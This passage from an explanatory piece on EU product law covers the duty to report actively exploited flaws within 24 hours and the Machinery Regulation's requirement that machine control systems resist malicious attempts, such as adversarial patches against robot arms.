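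Since September 2026 manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. This should improve the record of hostile use, although the reports go to the authorities, not the public. It will help least when manufacturers mistake attacks for malfunctions and so don't report them.

The Machinery Regulation addresses physical safety. From January 2027, a machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The wording doesn't require an attacker to break into the system, so an adversarial patch that made a robot arm swing at a worker could fall under it, while one that made the arm drop a toy probably wouldn't. Outside assessors must also check some safety components that use machine learning, but the text refers to "self-evolving behaviour",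 so it is open to dispute whether this includes a model that stops learning once it is sold. Most household appliances fall under other EU laws, so the regulation will do little for robot vacuums.
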